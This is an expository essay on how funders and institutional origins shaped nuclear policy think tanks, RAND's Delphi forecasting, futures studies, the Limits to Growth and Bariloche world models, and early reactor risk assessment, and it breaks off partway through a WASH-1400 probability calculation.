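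Donors who oppose nuclear weapons have interests too. Ploughshares says in *Our Grantees* that it wants to reduce and ultimately eliminate the threats from nuclear weapons, and it funds advocacy and work with Congress. Egeland and Pelopidas were studying funders with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons, so they did not count abolitionist donors and left them to future research. They assumed that money from the funders they studied encourages cautious advice even at a think tank that also takes money from abolitionists. Their own research program refuses money from both antinuclear activists and weapons makers. The Quincy Institute, which publicized their findings, opposes many American military interventions and began with money from foundations linked to George Soros and Charles Koch.

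Estefanía Terán Valdez, another speaker on the Quincy panel, concluded from a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries that the form of a grant may matter more than who gives it. General funding lets a think tank set its own agenda, while short project grants tie it to the donor's questions. One of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees, whose institute depended heavily on one funder, felt safer because the funder could not easily withdraw the money.

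### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The Quincy Institute reported in February 2025 that leading American foreign policy think tanks had received at least $35 million from defense companies and $110 million from foreign governments over the previous five years. More than a third of the think tanks it examined disclosed nothing about their donors. These figures cover all foreign policy, not just nuclear weapons. According to the institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, the US government had given think tanks at least $1.49 billion since 2019, $1.4 billion of it to RAND.

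Other foundations have replaced part of MacArthur's money. In April 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the largest foundation in the field, formed a consortium with Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens, with an initial $10.2 million for two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). Longview and Founders Pledge have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and careers do the most good.

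Nearly 500 applicants responded to the consortium's first call for proposals. In January 2026 it awarded $5.44 million to 12 of them, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Promising proposals totaled more than $68 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, so the consortium could fund only about 8 percent of them by value. With so little money available, donors' preferences strongly influence which questions researchers study.

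Three of the 12 projects concern nuclear dangers in space. Another, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, will model the effects of nuclear war, a subject for which federal agencies had no money. None of the titles mentions disarmament, though titles are a rough guide to what researchers will do. *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) lists disarmament agreements among the topics of a separate set of grants. One of those grants went to RAND to study whether new technologies could strengthen deterrence without a large increase in nuclear weapons.

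## Futures research between RAND, the Ford Foundation and the peace movement

Before the Ford Foundation paid for arms control centers, it helped start organized research on the future. Three groups with different backers took up this research between about 1950 and 1970, offering a rare chance to compare founding milieus. RAND, whose main patron was the Air Force, developed forecasting, which estimates what is likely. The French political scientist Bertrand de Jouvenel ran the Futuribles project with Ford money. Peace researchers and refugees from the Nazis built much of the field now called futures studies, which explores possible and desirable futures. In *The Future of the World*, the historian Jenny Andersson (2018) calls the early futurists a "motley crew". In *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, Seefried finds three styles of thought among them that roughly match these groups.

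### How Delphi works

RAND's researchers had to judge weapons nobody had built and crises that had not happened, so they often had little to go on except expert opinion. One RAND project looked at how to combine the tips of horse-racing handicappers, whose forecasts it could check within a day. But when experts meet in a room, the loudest may win, and people dislike abandoning a view they have just defended in front of colleagues. RAND's best-known answer to this problem was the Delphi method, which keeps the experts apart. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, names anonymity and feedback as its two essential elements.

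*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) explains the procedure with a forecast of the world's population in 2000. In the first round, each expert writes down an estimate. The organizers find the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. In the second round, they send these figures to the experts, who may revise their estimates and give reasons. Some might expect a low figure because of better birth control, others a high one because of medical advances. The organizers circulate the reasons without names, and in the third round the experts explain which ones they find unconvincing. In the fourth round, the experts see the counterarguments and give final estimates, whose median becomes the forecast.

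The figures in the table come from RAND's most famous Delphi study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). Its first round collected ideas for future inventions, and in later rounds the experts estimated the year by which each had an even chance of existing. Each entry gives the median year, with the middle half of the answers in parentheses.

| Forecast | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
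|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The range for hereditary defects shrank from 51 years to 20 while the median moved by only seven years, but the median for the drugs moved by 67 years. Across the four panels that answered repeated questions, the final range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the first. Gordon and Helmer could not tell how much of the narrowing came from the feedback, because they had reworded some questions between rounds and the panels' membership had changed.

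Experts can also come to agree without becoming more accurate. In an early Delphi experiment at RAND, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce munitions production by a set amount. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at first and about three times the smallest by the end, but nobody could check the answer. In 1964 RAND tried the method on almanac questions, where the truth was known. Brown reports that people who received feedback agreed more closely than a control group that answered twice without it, but were no more accurate. In a study by Robert Campbell, however, graduate students who used Delphi forecast 16 economic series more accurately than classmates who used ordinary methods and talked freely.

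RAND itself published the harshest criticism of Delphi. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted researchers to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. According to RAND, hundreds of Delphi studies had by then appeared in the West, the Soviet Union and Japan. The method survived, and although it was first applied to bombing targets, its later users were not tied to military questions. When Gordon searched a database of journals in 2008, most of the Delphi studies he found were in the health sciences. In one, 28 specialists from 12 countries worked out standard definitions of back pain.

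### The forecasts of 1964

Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Olaf Helmer, a RAND staff member, approached about 150 people for their study, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these respondents, 35 worked at RAND and another 7 were RAND consultants. They included 51 engineers, physical scientists, mathematicians and logicians, but only 9 social scientists. Five were writers, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels considered scientific breakthroughs, population control, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

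Gordon later listed many successes, including organ transplants, automatic translation, central data banks and desalination of seawater. His big misses included fusion power, weather control, general immunization against disease and a landing on Mars. He was assessing his own work, and some of the successes needed little foresight. For example, he counted oral contraceptives, which American doctors had been prescribing since 1960.

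The panels did badly on space and population. Their combined forecasts included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984. Gordon and Helmer attributed the space specialists' unusually close agreement about the near future to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep, but the plan behind it changed.

The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), written for RAND, points out that the world already had 7.8 billion by 2020. Extending the past trend would have given a higher figure than the panel's. Gordon and Helmer suspected at the time that the panel was too optimistic and wondered whether another round or two of argument would have changed its mind.

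The war panel put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10 percent. Its median estimate for war within 25 years fell from 25 percent in June 1963 to 20 percent in January 1964. Andersson writes that 25 percent of the experts thought nuclear war highly probable, apparently mistaking the median probability for a share of the panel. If war came, the panel saw a 45 percent chance that it would grow out of a political crisis and a 37 percent chance that it would grow out of a smaller war. It gave inadvertence 11 percent and a surprise attack without a crisis only 7 percent, though RAND had done much to publicize the danger of such an attack in the 1950s.

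The military setting shows most clearly in how Gordon and Helmer searched the other panels' answers for possible uses as weapons. In a table of these uses, they noted next to cheap oral contraceptives that someone might secretly put them in an enemy's water supply to reduce its population. They added a "non-aggressive version", in which the contraceptives would be given as aid to poor countries. They said they were not forecasting either use, but a public health institute would be unlikely to draw up such a table.

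Yet the study also contained warnings that had little to do with the Air Force. Gordon and Helmer worried that the world might produce plenty of food without distributing it fairly. A third of the automation panel expected social upheaval, and Gordon and Helmer thought robots might leave most people economically useless, so that earning a living would become a privilege. They also warned about the misuse of genetic engineering, and said they should have included a panel on international relations.

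### Two visions of the year 2000

In 1964 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked the sociologist Daniel Bell to form a group to study the next 25 years of American society. Its members included the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the political scientists Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington, and Herman Kahn, who had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute. According to Andersson, Bell cared less about prediction than about showing governments their options. He and his colleagues also wanted a theory of social development that could compete with Marxism.

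In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes a later test in which Richard Albright asked eight experts to judge the list. They rated about 45 percent of the forecasts as accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of them, and Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He acknowledges that many forecasts were vague and that there is no baseline, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

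The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The US government was testing the mining idea too, so that forecast need not reflect Kahn's background in nuclear strategy.

### Futuribles

The Congress for Cultural Freedom brought together European intellectuals who wanted to protect the arts and sciences from Marxism. In 1967 the public learned of its connections with the CIA. The Ford Foundation worked closely with the Congress and regarded European social science as a battleground. Andersson, who did research in the foundation's archives, traces the idea of using forecasting to influence the world order back to the Congress's seminars in Milan in 1955 and Rhodes in 1956.

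De Jouvenel was an odd choice for a defender of democracy. Between the wars he had argued for a planned economy and taken part in French fascist circles. By the mid-1950s he had become a pro-American liberal who feared the growing power of the state, and this seems to have won over the Americans. He apparently met Waldemar Nielsen, a Ford program officer, at the Rhodes seminar. It was Nielsen who proposed a French think tank on the future, a subject in which de Jouvenel had shown no particular interest until then.

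In 1962 de Jouvenel asked Ford for money to publish essays by great thinkers on the future of democratic institutions. He called them *futuribles*, from the French for "possible futures". Ford quickly sent him to Poona, India, to set up a second office, and Nielsen tried to create another in North Africa. Ford wanted to offer developing countries a liberal alternative to the long-term plans they were adopting under Marxist influence.

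De Jouvenel soon abandoned his planned study of democracy in Africa and Asia. He had become fascinated by what anyone can know about the future. In *The Art of Conjecture* he argued that reliable facts concern only the past, so the future cannot be an object of science in the usual sense. A researcher can study the many developments that might grow out of the present, but people still have to choose among them. At a conference that Futuribles organized at Yale in the mid-1960s, he criticized game theory, in front of some of its leading theorists, for reducing the future to a few predictable outcomes.

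Officials at Ford complained that he had strayed from the project's purpose. Andersson cites one such memo from August 1962, but the grant ran until 1967, when Ford did not renew it. His change of subject is one likely reason. Another historian, Leena Riska-Campbell, suggests that American interest in France declined after President de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command in 1966. Both explanations could be true, but the timing fits the second better, since Ford had tolerated his philosophy for years.

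Ford had chosen de Jouvenel, the theme and even the location of the Indian office, but it couldn't make him keep pursuing the question it wanted studied. Its money still had lasting effects. Bell and other American social scientists sat on the Futuribles board, and de Jouvenel met the forecasters at RAND through Bell. He answered questionnaires for the 1964 study and became the main link between the RAND forecasters and the Europeans, including some who disliked everything RAND stood for.

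### The charge against forecasting

Robert Jungk, a West German journalist who had written a bestseller about the Manhattan Project, also attended the Yale conference. He compared the forecasters to cowboys and thought they might help bring about the war they were predicting. He and Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research, started Mankind 2000, a group that grew out of a 1964 meeting of disarmament campaigners in London. Seefried dates the group's Oslo congress to 1967, and Andersson to 1968.

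The group's ideas predated its founding. Jungk, the political scientist Ossip Flechtheim and the Dutch planner Fred Polak had all experienced the Nazi takeover in Europe, as refugees or in the resistance. They had seen what a totalitarian state could do with technology, and they wondered whether people could still think of the future with hope. Flechtheim coined the word "futurology" while in exile in the United States in the 1940s, using it to mean a more systematic kind of utopian thinking. In 1955 Polak argued that societies move toward the futures they can imagine, and that advertisers, politicians and generals had taken over imagining them.

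In the volume from the Oslo congress, Jungk and Galtung published an estimate that governments, militaries and large corporations had ordered and paid for at least four-fifths of the work in the field. They give no counting method in the passage, so the figure is best read as an informed guess. They feared that whoever defined the future would control part of the present, and that poor countries would come to see their own future as catching up with rich ones. Critics of Delphi complained, in Andersson's summary, that it assessed the probability of nuclear war "but never questioned its desirability".

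Taken literally, this complaint is unfair to the 1964 study. Gordon and Helmer called even a 20 percent risk of war "clearly intolerable", and their panel rated 42 ways of preventing war by how desirable, effective and likely they were. A fair version of the complaint is that a panel with many members from RAND proposed and ranked the measures, and nobody asked the people who would live with the results. The panel ranked a buildup of Western conventional forces first and unilateral American steps toward disarmament last, although a UN police force that no country could veto also ranked high. Jungk's alternative was the "future workshop", where ordinary citizens discussed what they feared and wanted, whether for a hospital or for the world.

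The critics had different backgrounds from RAND's forecasters and saw the importance of choice earlier, which supports the view that origins mattered. But the other groups also recognized choice. De Jouvenel and Bell both treated the future as a matter of choice, and Gordon and Helmer defined forecasting as mapping several possible futures instead of predicting one. Flechtheim, one of the critics, also had support from an American foundation. His main book on futurology grew out of a political science handbook for which the Rockefeller Foundation had paid him.

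Soviet forecasting grew out of the five-year plans, and the leading forecasters had official approval. Forecasters there had no Air Force contract and no fear of Marxism, yet the sociologist Igor Bestuzhev-Lada wrote about getting people to create the future they desired in words that Andersson thinks could have come from Helmer. This suggests that the forecasters' managerial outlook came more from working close to a powerful government than from any particular patron.

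### The critics' federation

In 1972 futurists from both sides of the Cold War met in Bucharest and agreed to found what became the World Futures Studies Federation. People who had objected to military and corporate money accepted the hospitality of Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship, which kept them under surveillance, because they wanted a place where Eastern Europeans could take part. A party official objected to the plural "futures" because under Communist doctrine there was only one future.

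The federation rejected establishment forecasting, and RAND's forecasters never joined it. But its headquarters were at de Jouvenel's Futuribles in Paris, and his book became something like its bible, so it depended partly on a network that the Ford Foundation had paid to create. Former members told Andersson that they had not known about de Jouvenel's American connections.

The federation claimed to speak for the whole world, but UNESCO twice refused it a closer relationship because its membership did not represent the world well enough. In 1980 it had 152 members from Europe, 71 from North America, 30 from Africa and 30 from Asia. By these figures, Europeans and North Americans made up 79 percent of the membership, close to the four-fifths that Jungk and Galtung had complained about in the field's funding.

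Lack of money explains part of this, since world conferences are expensive to attend and the federation had little to spend. But the scientific committee also turned down an invitation to meet in Tanzania in 1973 because it did not believe an African country could organize the event. The Moroccan UNESCO official Mahdi Elmandjra later arranged conferences in Cairo and Rabat, but the Arab-Israeli conflict cut short the conversations he had hoped for.

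Few of the field's public figures were women. *The Futurists*, Alvin Toffler's popular collection from the early 1970s, presented 23 leading futurists, only one of them a woman, Margaret Mead. He included the economist Kenneth Boulding but not his wife Elise, a peace activist who translated Polak's book into English and became a central member of the federation. Toffler's selection shows whom readers heard about, though it is weak evidence of who was doing the work.

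At first, the federation's members mostly saw the world's problem as the division between two superpowers. Eleonora Masini, an Italian sociologist, feminist and peace activist who became one of its early presidents, worked to shift its attention toward development and peace. Questions about women, minorities and different cultures entered the field on a larger scale in the 1980s and 1990s. Around the same time, the writer Ziauddin Sardar argued that the West was colonizing the future as it had once colonized territory.

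Inayatullah, in *Futures Studies*, makes a similar point about planners who treat the future as a single place to conquer. He wants researchers to combine prediction with other approaches. A population forecaster, for example, should also ask how different civilizations think about population, and why people describe it as a problem of poor countries instead of relating it to consumption in rich ones. RAND's 1964 population panel took a narrower approach, asking about birth rates, death rates and food under the title "Population Control".

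Like Jungk, Inayatullah wants the people affected by a decision to develop their own pictures of the future. But he writes that the field's clients include governments and corporations, and that organizations usually house futures research in their planning departments. According to him, administrators agree to consider the future in order to gain allies, funding or prestige, and rarely to change how their institutions work.

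## The Limits to Growth and the Latin American reply

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) came out the same year that futurists met in Bucharest to plan their federation, and it reached a far larger audience than any of them had. It warned that if population and industry kept growing, they would exceed what the planet could support within about a century and then collapse. The historian Frank Uekoetter puts the book's sales at 12 million copies, and the journalist Thomas Wagner puts them at around 30 million.

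### An industrialist, a foundation and an engineer

The Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei and the chemist Alexander King founded the Club of Rome in 1968, and the club commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. Oltmans (1974) writes in *Die Grenzen des Wachstums. Pro und Contra* that Peccei had run the office-machine company Olivetti, chaired a consulting firm and started Adela, an investment company that promoted private enterprise in Latin America. King directed science policy at the OECD, the organization of the rich market economies. Andersson (2019) writes in *The future of the Western world* that by the late 1960s King was convinced that growth based on extracting resources was ending.

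The Club first turned to Hasan Ozbekhan, a Turkish-born systems theorist who had worked at RAND. In his design, the world's problems could be solved only if people in the West changed their values. He stepped down after his proposal was criticized. Jay Forrester of MIT then invited the Club's members to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Forrester had worked on servomechanisms, machines that use feedback to correct their own motion, and on early digital computers before he became a professor of management. His method, system dynamics, represented a company as stocks, such as goods in a warehouse, and the flows that fill and empty them. He applied the method to the whole world in a rough model called World2, which a team led by Dennis Meadows developed into World3.

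The Volkswagen Foundation in West Germany funded The Limits to Growth, although its referees doubted the method, the likely results and Meadows himself. The funding doesn't explain the conclusions well, since neither a foundation named after a carmaker nor a club of industrialists had an obvious reason to want the conclusion that industrial growth must stop. The change of designer from Ozbekhan to Forrester probably mattered more, because Ozbekhan had wanted to ask what people should value, while Forrester's method was suited to things that can be counted.

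### How World3 works

World3 tracks five main quantities for the world as a whole: population, industrial output, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. More food supports more people, but industry causes pollution, which reduces food production and so slows population growth, as *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) summarizes.

An example with invented numbers shows how the loop between industry and resources can stop growth. Suppose an economy has 100 machines, of which 5 wear out each year. If all of them are free to build new machines, they can make 10 a year, so the economy grows by 5 percent. As the best ores run out, mining takes up more of the machines, which leaves fewer to build new ones. Once half of them are mining, the rest can build only 5 a year, just enough to replace those that wear out, and growth stops. When 60 percent are mining,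 the economy gains 4 machines a year and loses 5, so it shrinks while the ore keeps getting harder to reach.

Growth can go past a limit because of delays. Pollution that grows by 3.5 percent a year doubles in 20 years, so if people notice the harm only 20 years after pollution passes the safe level, it will by then be twice that level. In general, a quantity growing at a rate *g* reaches e^(*gT*) times its limit after a delay of *T* years. Halving the growth rate in this example lowers the multiple from 2 to about 1.4. If the excess pollution also ruins soil, the safe level itself falls, and people end up with less than if they had stopped in time.

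The team's standard run assumed no major change in how the world had developed. Food, industry and population grew exponentially until dwindling resources slowed industry down. Population and pollution kept rising for a while because of delays in the system, and then a lack of food and medical care raised the death rate, as *Gompertz and Verhulst frameworks for growth and decay description* (2011) explains. When the team doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. In other runs, early limits on births and industrial capital kept the world stable. The standard run put the collapse in the twenty-first century, although critics have often claimed that the book predicted it by 2000.

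RAND's forecasters had asked separate panels about population, technology and war. The MIT group showed how solving one problem could cause another, and why waiting for clear evidence of harm could mean acting too late. The group also showed how little a larger stock of resources helps when use grows exponentially. A stock that would last *S* years at today's rate of use lasts ln(1 + *gS*)/*g* years if use grows at rate *g*. World3 started with enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate. If use grew by 2 percent a year, they would last about 90 years, and doubling them would add only about 30 more.

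### The Sussex group's reply

The same arithmetic gives a much longer supply if technology also improves every year. If each product needs 2 percent less metal than the year before, use stops growing and the 250-year stock lasts 250 years. This was the main point of *Models of Doom* (1973), by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda, Keith Pavitt and other science policy researchers at the University of Sussex. They noticed that the MIT group let population and industry grow exponentially but allowed technology only limited improvements. When they added steady improvements of a percent or two a year in finding resources, controlling pollution and growing food, the collapse was postponed indefinitely.

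Critics also objected that World3 had no explicit prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more of it, recycle it or use aluminum instead. The MIT group replied that new technology takes time and money, and that nobody could count on it to improve forever. Neither group could settle this by running the model again, because the rate of future progress was one of its inputs.

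### A catastrophe that had already happened

Latin American scholars raised a different objection. They had seen early results from World3 at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro that the Club of Rome helped organize. The Brazilian political scientist Helio Jaguaribe, in *El estudio del futuro y de la supervivencia del hombre*, complained that all the predicted catastrophes were demographic and physical, and that the modelers had ignored how societies would react. The group asked the Bariloche Foundation, a research institute in Argentina, to build another model under the geologist Amílcar Herrera. In the preface to Bruckmann (1976), *Latin American World Model*, Herrera says that the Club of Rome itself paid for the feasibility study and that Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body, paid for the rest.

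Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976), in *Catastrophe or New Society?*, wrote that the predicted catastrophe was "already a reality for the majority of mankind", who lived with hunger, illiteracy, bad housing and early death. They openly took an egalitarian and essentially socialist society as their goal and asked whether the world had the material means to reach it. In that society, everyone would have 3,000 calories and 100 grams of protein a day, 12 years of schooling and a decent house. They assumed in their model that every country would begin to pursue these aims in 1980.

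For each simulated year, the computer divided capital and labor among food, housing, education, capital goods, and all other goods and services. It could substitute labor for capital, which matters in countries with many workers and few machines. The aim was to maximize life expectancy at birth, which Herrera and colleagues preferred to national output because it reflects how most people live. They also needed a common measure to decide between, say, another school and another thousand houses. The model included constraints, such as not letting the satisfaction of any basic need fall from one year to the next. Birth rates declined as living conditions improved, following statistical patterns across countries.

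| Region | When basic needs are met | If technological progress ends by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | Within the first few years | No later |
| Latin America | Early 1990s | Later, with little to spare for other goods |
| Africa | 2008 | Never; the economy collapses |
| Asia | Never in the standard run; 2020 with higher crop yields | Never; the economy collapses |

In the standard run, Asia had cultivated all its available land by 2010, and after 2040 its food supply fell below what people need to survive. Raising yields from 4 to 6 metric tons per hectare prevented this shortfall until at least 2060. Herrera and colleagues therefore did find one physical limit, though they considered it local and avoidable.

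Equality made a large difference. If each region kept its existing distribution of income, average income would have to rise much further before the poorest fifth of people could meet their basic needs. Africa would reach that point in 2046 instead of 2008, and Latin America in 2043 instead of 1992. To meet the earlier dates without redistribution, most developing regions' economies would have to grow by 10 to 12 percent a year, which the group thought impossible.

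### Weak points of the Bariloche model

In *World Modelling from the Bottom Up* (1975), the American economist William Nordhaus reviewed a version of the model that the group had presented in Austria in 1974. He thought it a significant improvement on *The Limits to Growth* and agreed that the needs of today's poor should be a high priority, but he did not think the model was ready to guide policy.

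Nordhaus's main objection was that the computer optimized only one year ahead. A society with a fixed store of food that maximized this year's life expectancy would eat everything now and starve next year. Herrera's group had prevented such results by holding investment between 21 and 25 percent of output until basic needs were met. Nordhaus could see no ethical or economic reason for this rule. The group later explained that finding the quickest route to its goals would have taken too long even on the fastest computers available.

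The 1974 version assumed no technological progress. Africa and Asia failed to meet their needs on their own but succeeded with aid from rich countries, and the group concluded that aid could decisively help rescue more than half of humanity. When Nordhaus and others questioned the assumption, the group ran the model with US productivity growth from 1889 to 1953, and every region quickly met its needs without aid. The 1976 book assumed modest progress and concluded that aid would not be decisive. Within two years, the group had reversed one of its main political conclusions because it changed its assumption about technology, which had also made a large difference to World3's results.

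Life expectancy, the model's measure of success, could also mislead. In the standard run for Asia, it was still about 66 years around 2040, even though food was running short, because the formula also counted schooling and housing and set no minimum for food. The group stopped the run there because the figure had become meaningless.

The model's most important gap was the environment. It had no variables for resources or pollution, and the group assumed that the cost of raw materials and energy would stay roughly constant until 2060. The group had some evidence for this assumption. Known reserves of most minerals were larger than in 1900, although the world had since used more than the reserves known then. The labor and capital needed to produce minerals in the United States had fallen since 1890, the opposite of what happens in World3's resource loop. But the group also expected nuclear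 power to provide more than half of the world's electricity by 2000, about three times the share it actually provided.

Herrera and colleagues calculated that waste heat from a rich world of ten billion people would warm the air by only about 0.3 °C, and they discussed signs that the Earth was cooling. Their chapter on physical limits does not mention carbon dioxide. This was a blind spot in the strict sense, because *The Limits to Growth*, the book they were answering, had printed a graph of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

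### Two ideas of disaster

For the MIT group, disaster meant a future fall in the world's population and output. Their model, World3, had no regions, so it could not show that people in one part of the world were already hungry. According to the Bariloche group's figures for 1960, people in the developed countries ate 2,980 calories a day, while people in Asia, where more than half of the population lived, ate 1,985. The average for all four regions comes to about 2,360, which hides how little people in Asia ate.

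The Bariloche group, by contrast, counted present deprivation as the disaster and divided the world into regions to measure it. Because it treated resources and pollution as costs, it could not have found the kind of collapse that worried the MIT group. Better data would not have removed this difference. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) similarly argues that the long debate about World3's accuracy has distracted from the value judgments in the design of its twelve scenarios.

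The researchers' origins plausibly explain much of the contrast, since people from poor countries were most likely to object that the catastrophe had already begun. Origins explain less of the argument over technology, which researchers in Britain and the United States had started. The Club of Rome also saw inequality as a problem. Its executive committee called for a fairer distribution of wealth in a statement reprinted as *The Club of Rome on "The Limits to Growth"* (1972) by the online archive German History in Documents and Images. In 1976 the Club published a report by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen that proposed giving developing countries control over their own natural resources.

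The Bariloche Foundation had little chance to develop its model further. After the military took power in Argentina in 1976, the government demanded that the foundation dismiss some researchers and began to control the content of their work. The foundation refused and sold land to compensate its staff, and at least one researcher disappeared, according to Encyclopedia.pub, an online reference site.

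### The rich countries' answer

In 1974 the UN General Assembly voted for a New International Economic Order, in which developing countries would control their own resources and gain a larger share of world industry. Western governments feared this plan. The following year, at Japan's request, the OECD created a project called Interfutures, with about forty consultants led by the French engineer Jacques Lesourne. Andersson, who used the OECD's archives, argues that it was meant to offer an alternative to both the New International Economic Order and *The Limits to Growth*.

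The planners worried that the West might decline if developing countries acted together, commodity prices jumped and Western economies failed to adapt. An early draft rejected the idea that the whole world shared the same problems: "Their problems are not ours." It made an exception for cross-border pollution, but estimated that solving it would cost only 1 percent of GDP. Interfutures staff preferred scenarios to world models, which they considered deterministic and biased against Western interests. They favored a future in which the world market expanded, countries such as Brazil, India and Algeria joined it as industrial nations, and Western governments dealt with public spending and rigid labor markets at home.

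The Interfutures team and the Bariloche group both believed that the world could manage its physical limits, but the Interfutures team wanted to preserve the market economy and the Bariloche group wanted to replace it. The interests of the OECD's members help explain which danger Interfutures focused on, although King had developed his doubts about growth inside the OECD only a few years earlier. After the oil crisis and the UN vote, the OECD's governments had a more immediate threat to think about.

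### Checking World3 against the data

The Australian researcher Graham Turner later compared World3's runs with what had happened and found that the data most closely matched a run that ends in collapse. In the standard run, human welfare stops rising around 2020 and collapse begins around 2030, according to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2020). In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington compared four runs with newer data. The two that fitted best were one in which resources are more plentiful and pollution causes a collapse, and one in which technology advances quickly and the decline is milder. In both, food production, industrial output and welfare stop growing within a decade or so.

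These runs had barely diverged by the time her data ended, so a good match could not show which of them the world was following. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, had a computer adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight series of data. Their version still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, though most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. This shows that the model's collapse doesn't depend on the exact numbers chosen in the 1970s. But the data come almost entirely from a period of growth, and until a curve nears its peak, one that will level off can look just like one that will crash. The equations that turn growth into decline come from the original model and have not yet been tested against data.

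In January 2026, Berndt Warm published a newer comparison, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, as a guest post on a blog. According to *Limits to Growth Update*, he uses motor vehicle production to represent industrial output and finds signs of slowing growth. This is weak evidence, because car production can level off when most families who want a car have one, or when people spend their money on something else.

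A better way to test the standard run would be to check the cause of the decline. In World3, a growing share of capital goes into obtaining resources before industry begins to shrink. Herrera and colleagues estimated in the 1970s that fuels and other minerals made up only 2 or 3 percent of national output in most countries. If that share rose for many years while industrial growth slowed, it would support the MIT group's explanation in a way that a peak in car production cannot.

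## Reactor engineers, psychologists and the measurement of environmental risk

While the MIT group was modeling the future of the world, American nuclear engineers were trying to estimate how likely a power reactor was to kill people living nearby. Much of modern risk analysis grew out of their estimates. Many of these engineers had spent their careers in nuclear energy and hoped the results would reassure the public.

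### Starr's comparison of voluntary and involuntary risks

Chauncey Starr had run Atomics International, a company that built reactors, before he became dean of engineering at UCLA. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", his 1969 paper in Science, he asked how much danger society already accepts. He assumed that through long trial and error, people had reached a tolerable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar activities. If so, a researcher could infer their preferences from accident statistics. He measured danger in deaths per person per hour of exposure, and benefit in money.

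Starr separated risks that people choose, such as skiing, smoking and flying private planes, from risks that society imposes on them, such as electric power. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times as much risk when they choose it. He also thought that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as valuable can be eight times as dangerous. By this standard, reactors had to be very safe, and Starr believed they were. He also counted about four deaths a year for each conventional million-kilowatt power station, a useful comparison because a country that gives up reactors still needs electricity from other sources.

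His main assumption is doubtful. People may put up with a danger because they don't know about it or can't afford to avoid it, in which case the death rate is weak evidence of what they would accept. Otway and Cohen (1975) noted in *Revealed Preferences* that another way to find out was to ask people in a survey.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk of a serious accident. Hendrie (1979), who chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after it replaced the AEC as regulator, stated that the AEC had told Congress the study would help it advise on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short official history by the NRC, acknowledges that some AEC officials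 also wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters.

A 1957 government study had estimated how bad an accident could be but included little about how likely one was. As Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the likelihood from the failure rates of individual components, a method now called probabilistic risk assessment. His team borrowed its tools from the Defense Department and NASA. The study took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team included fault-tree specialists from Boeing and staff from the weapons laboratories at Sandia and Livermore, and UCLA did the work on other risks. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often known by its report number, WASH-1400.

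The analysts used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the stuck valves, broken pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. To get the probability of a whole accident, they multiplied the probability of the first event by the probability of each later failure, given everything that had already happened.

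One of their sequences begins when a plant loses power from the grid, which they expected to happen about 0.2 times a year. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, because the radioactive material in its fuel goes on decaying, so something must keep cooling it. The backup system that supplies water for this has a 0.00015 chance of failing. The chance that grid power is still off an hour later is 0.2. The core therefore melts in this way with a yearly probability of

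0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006,

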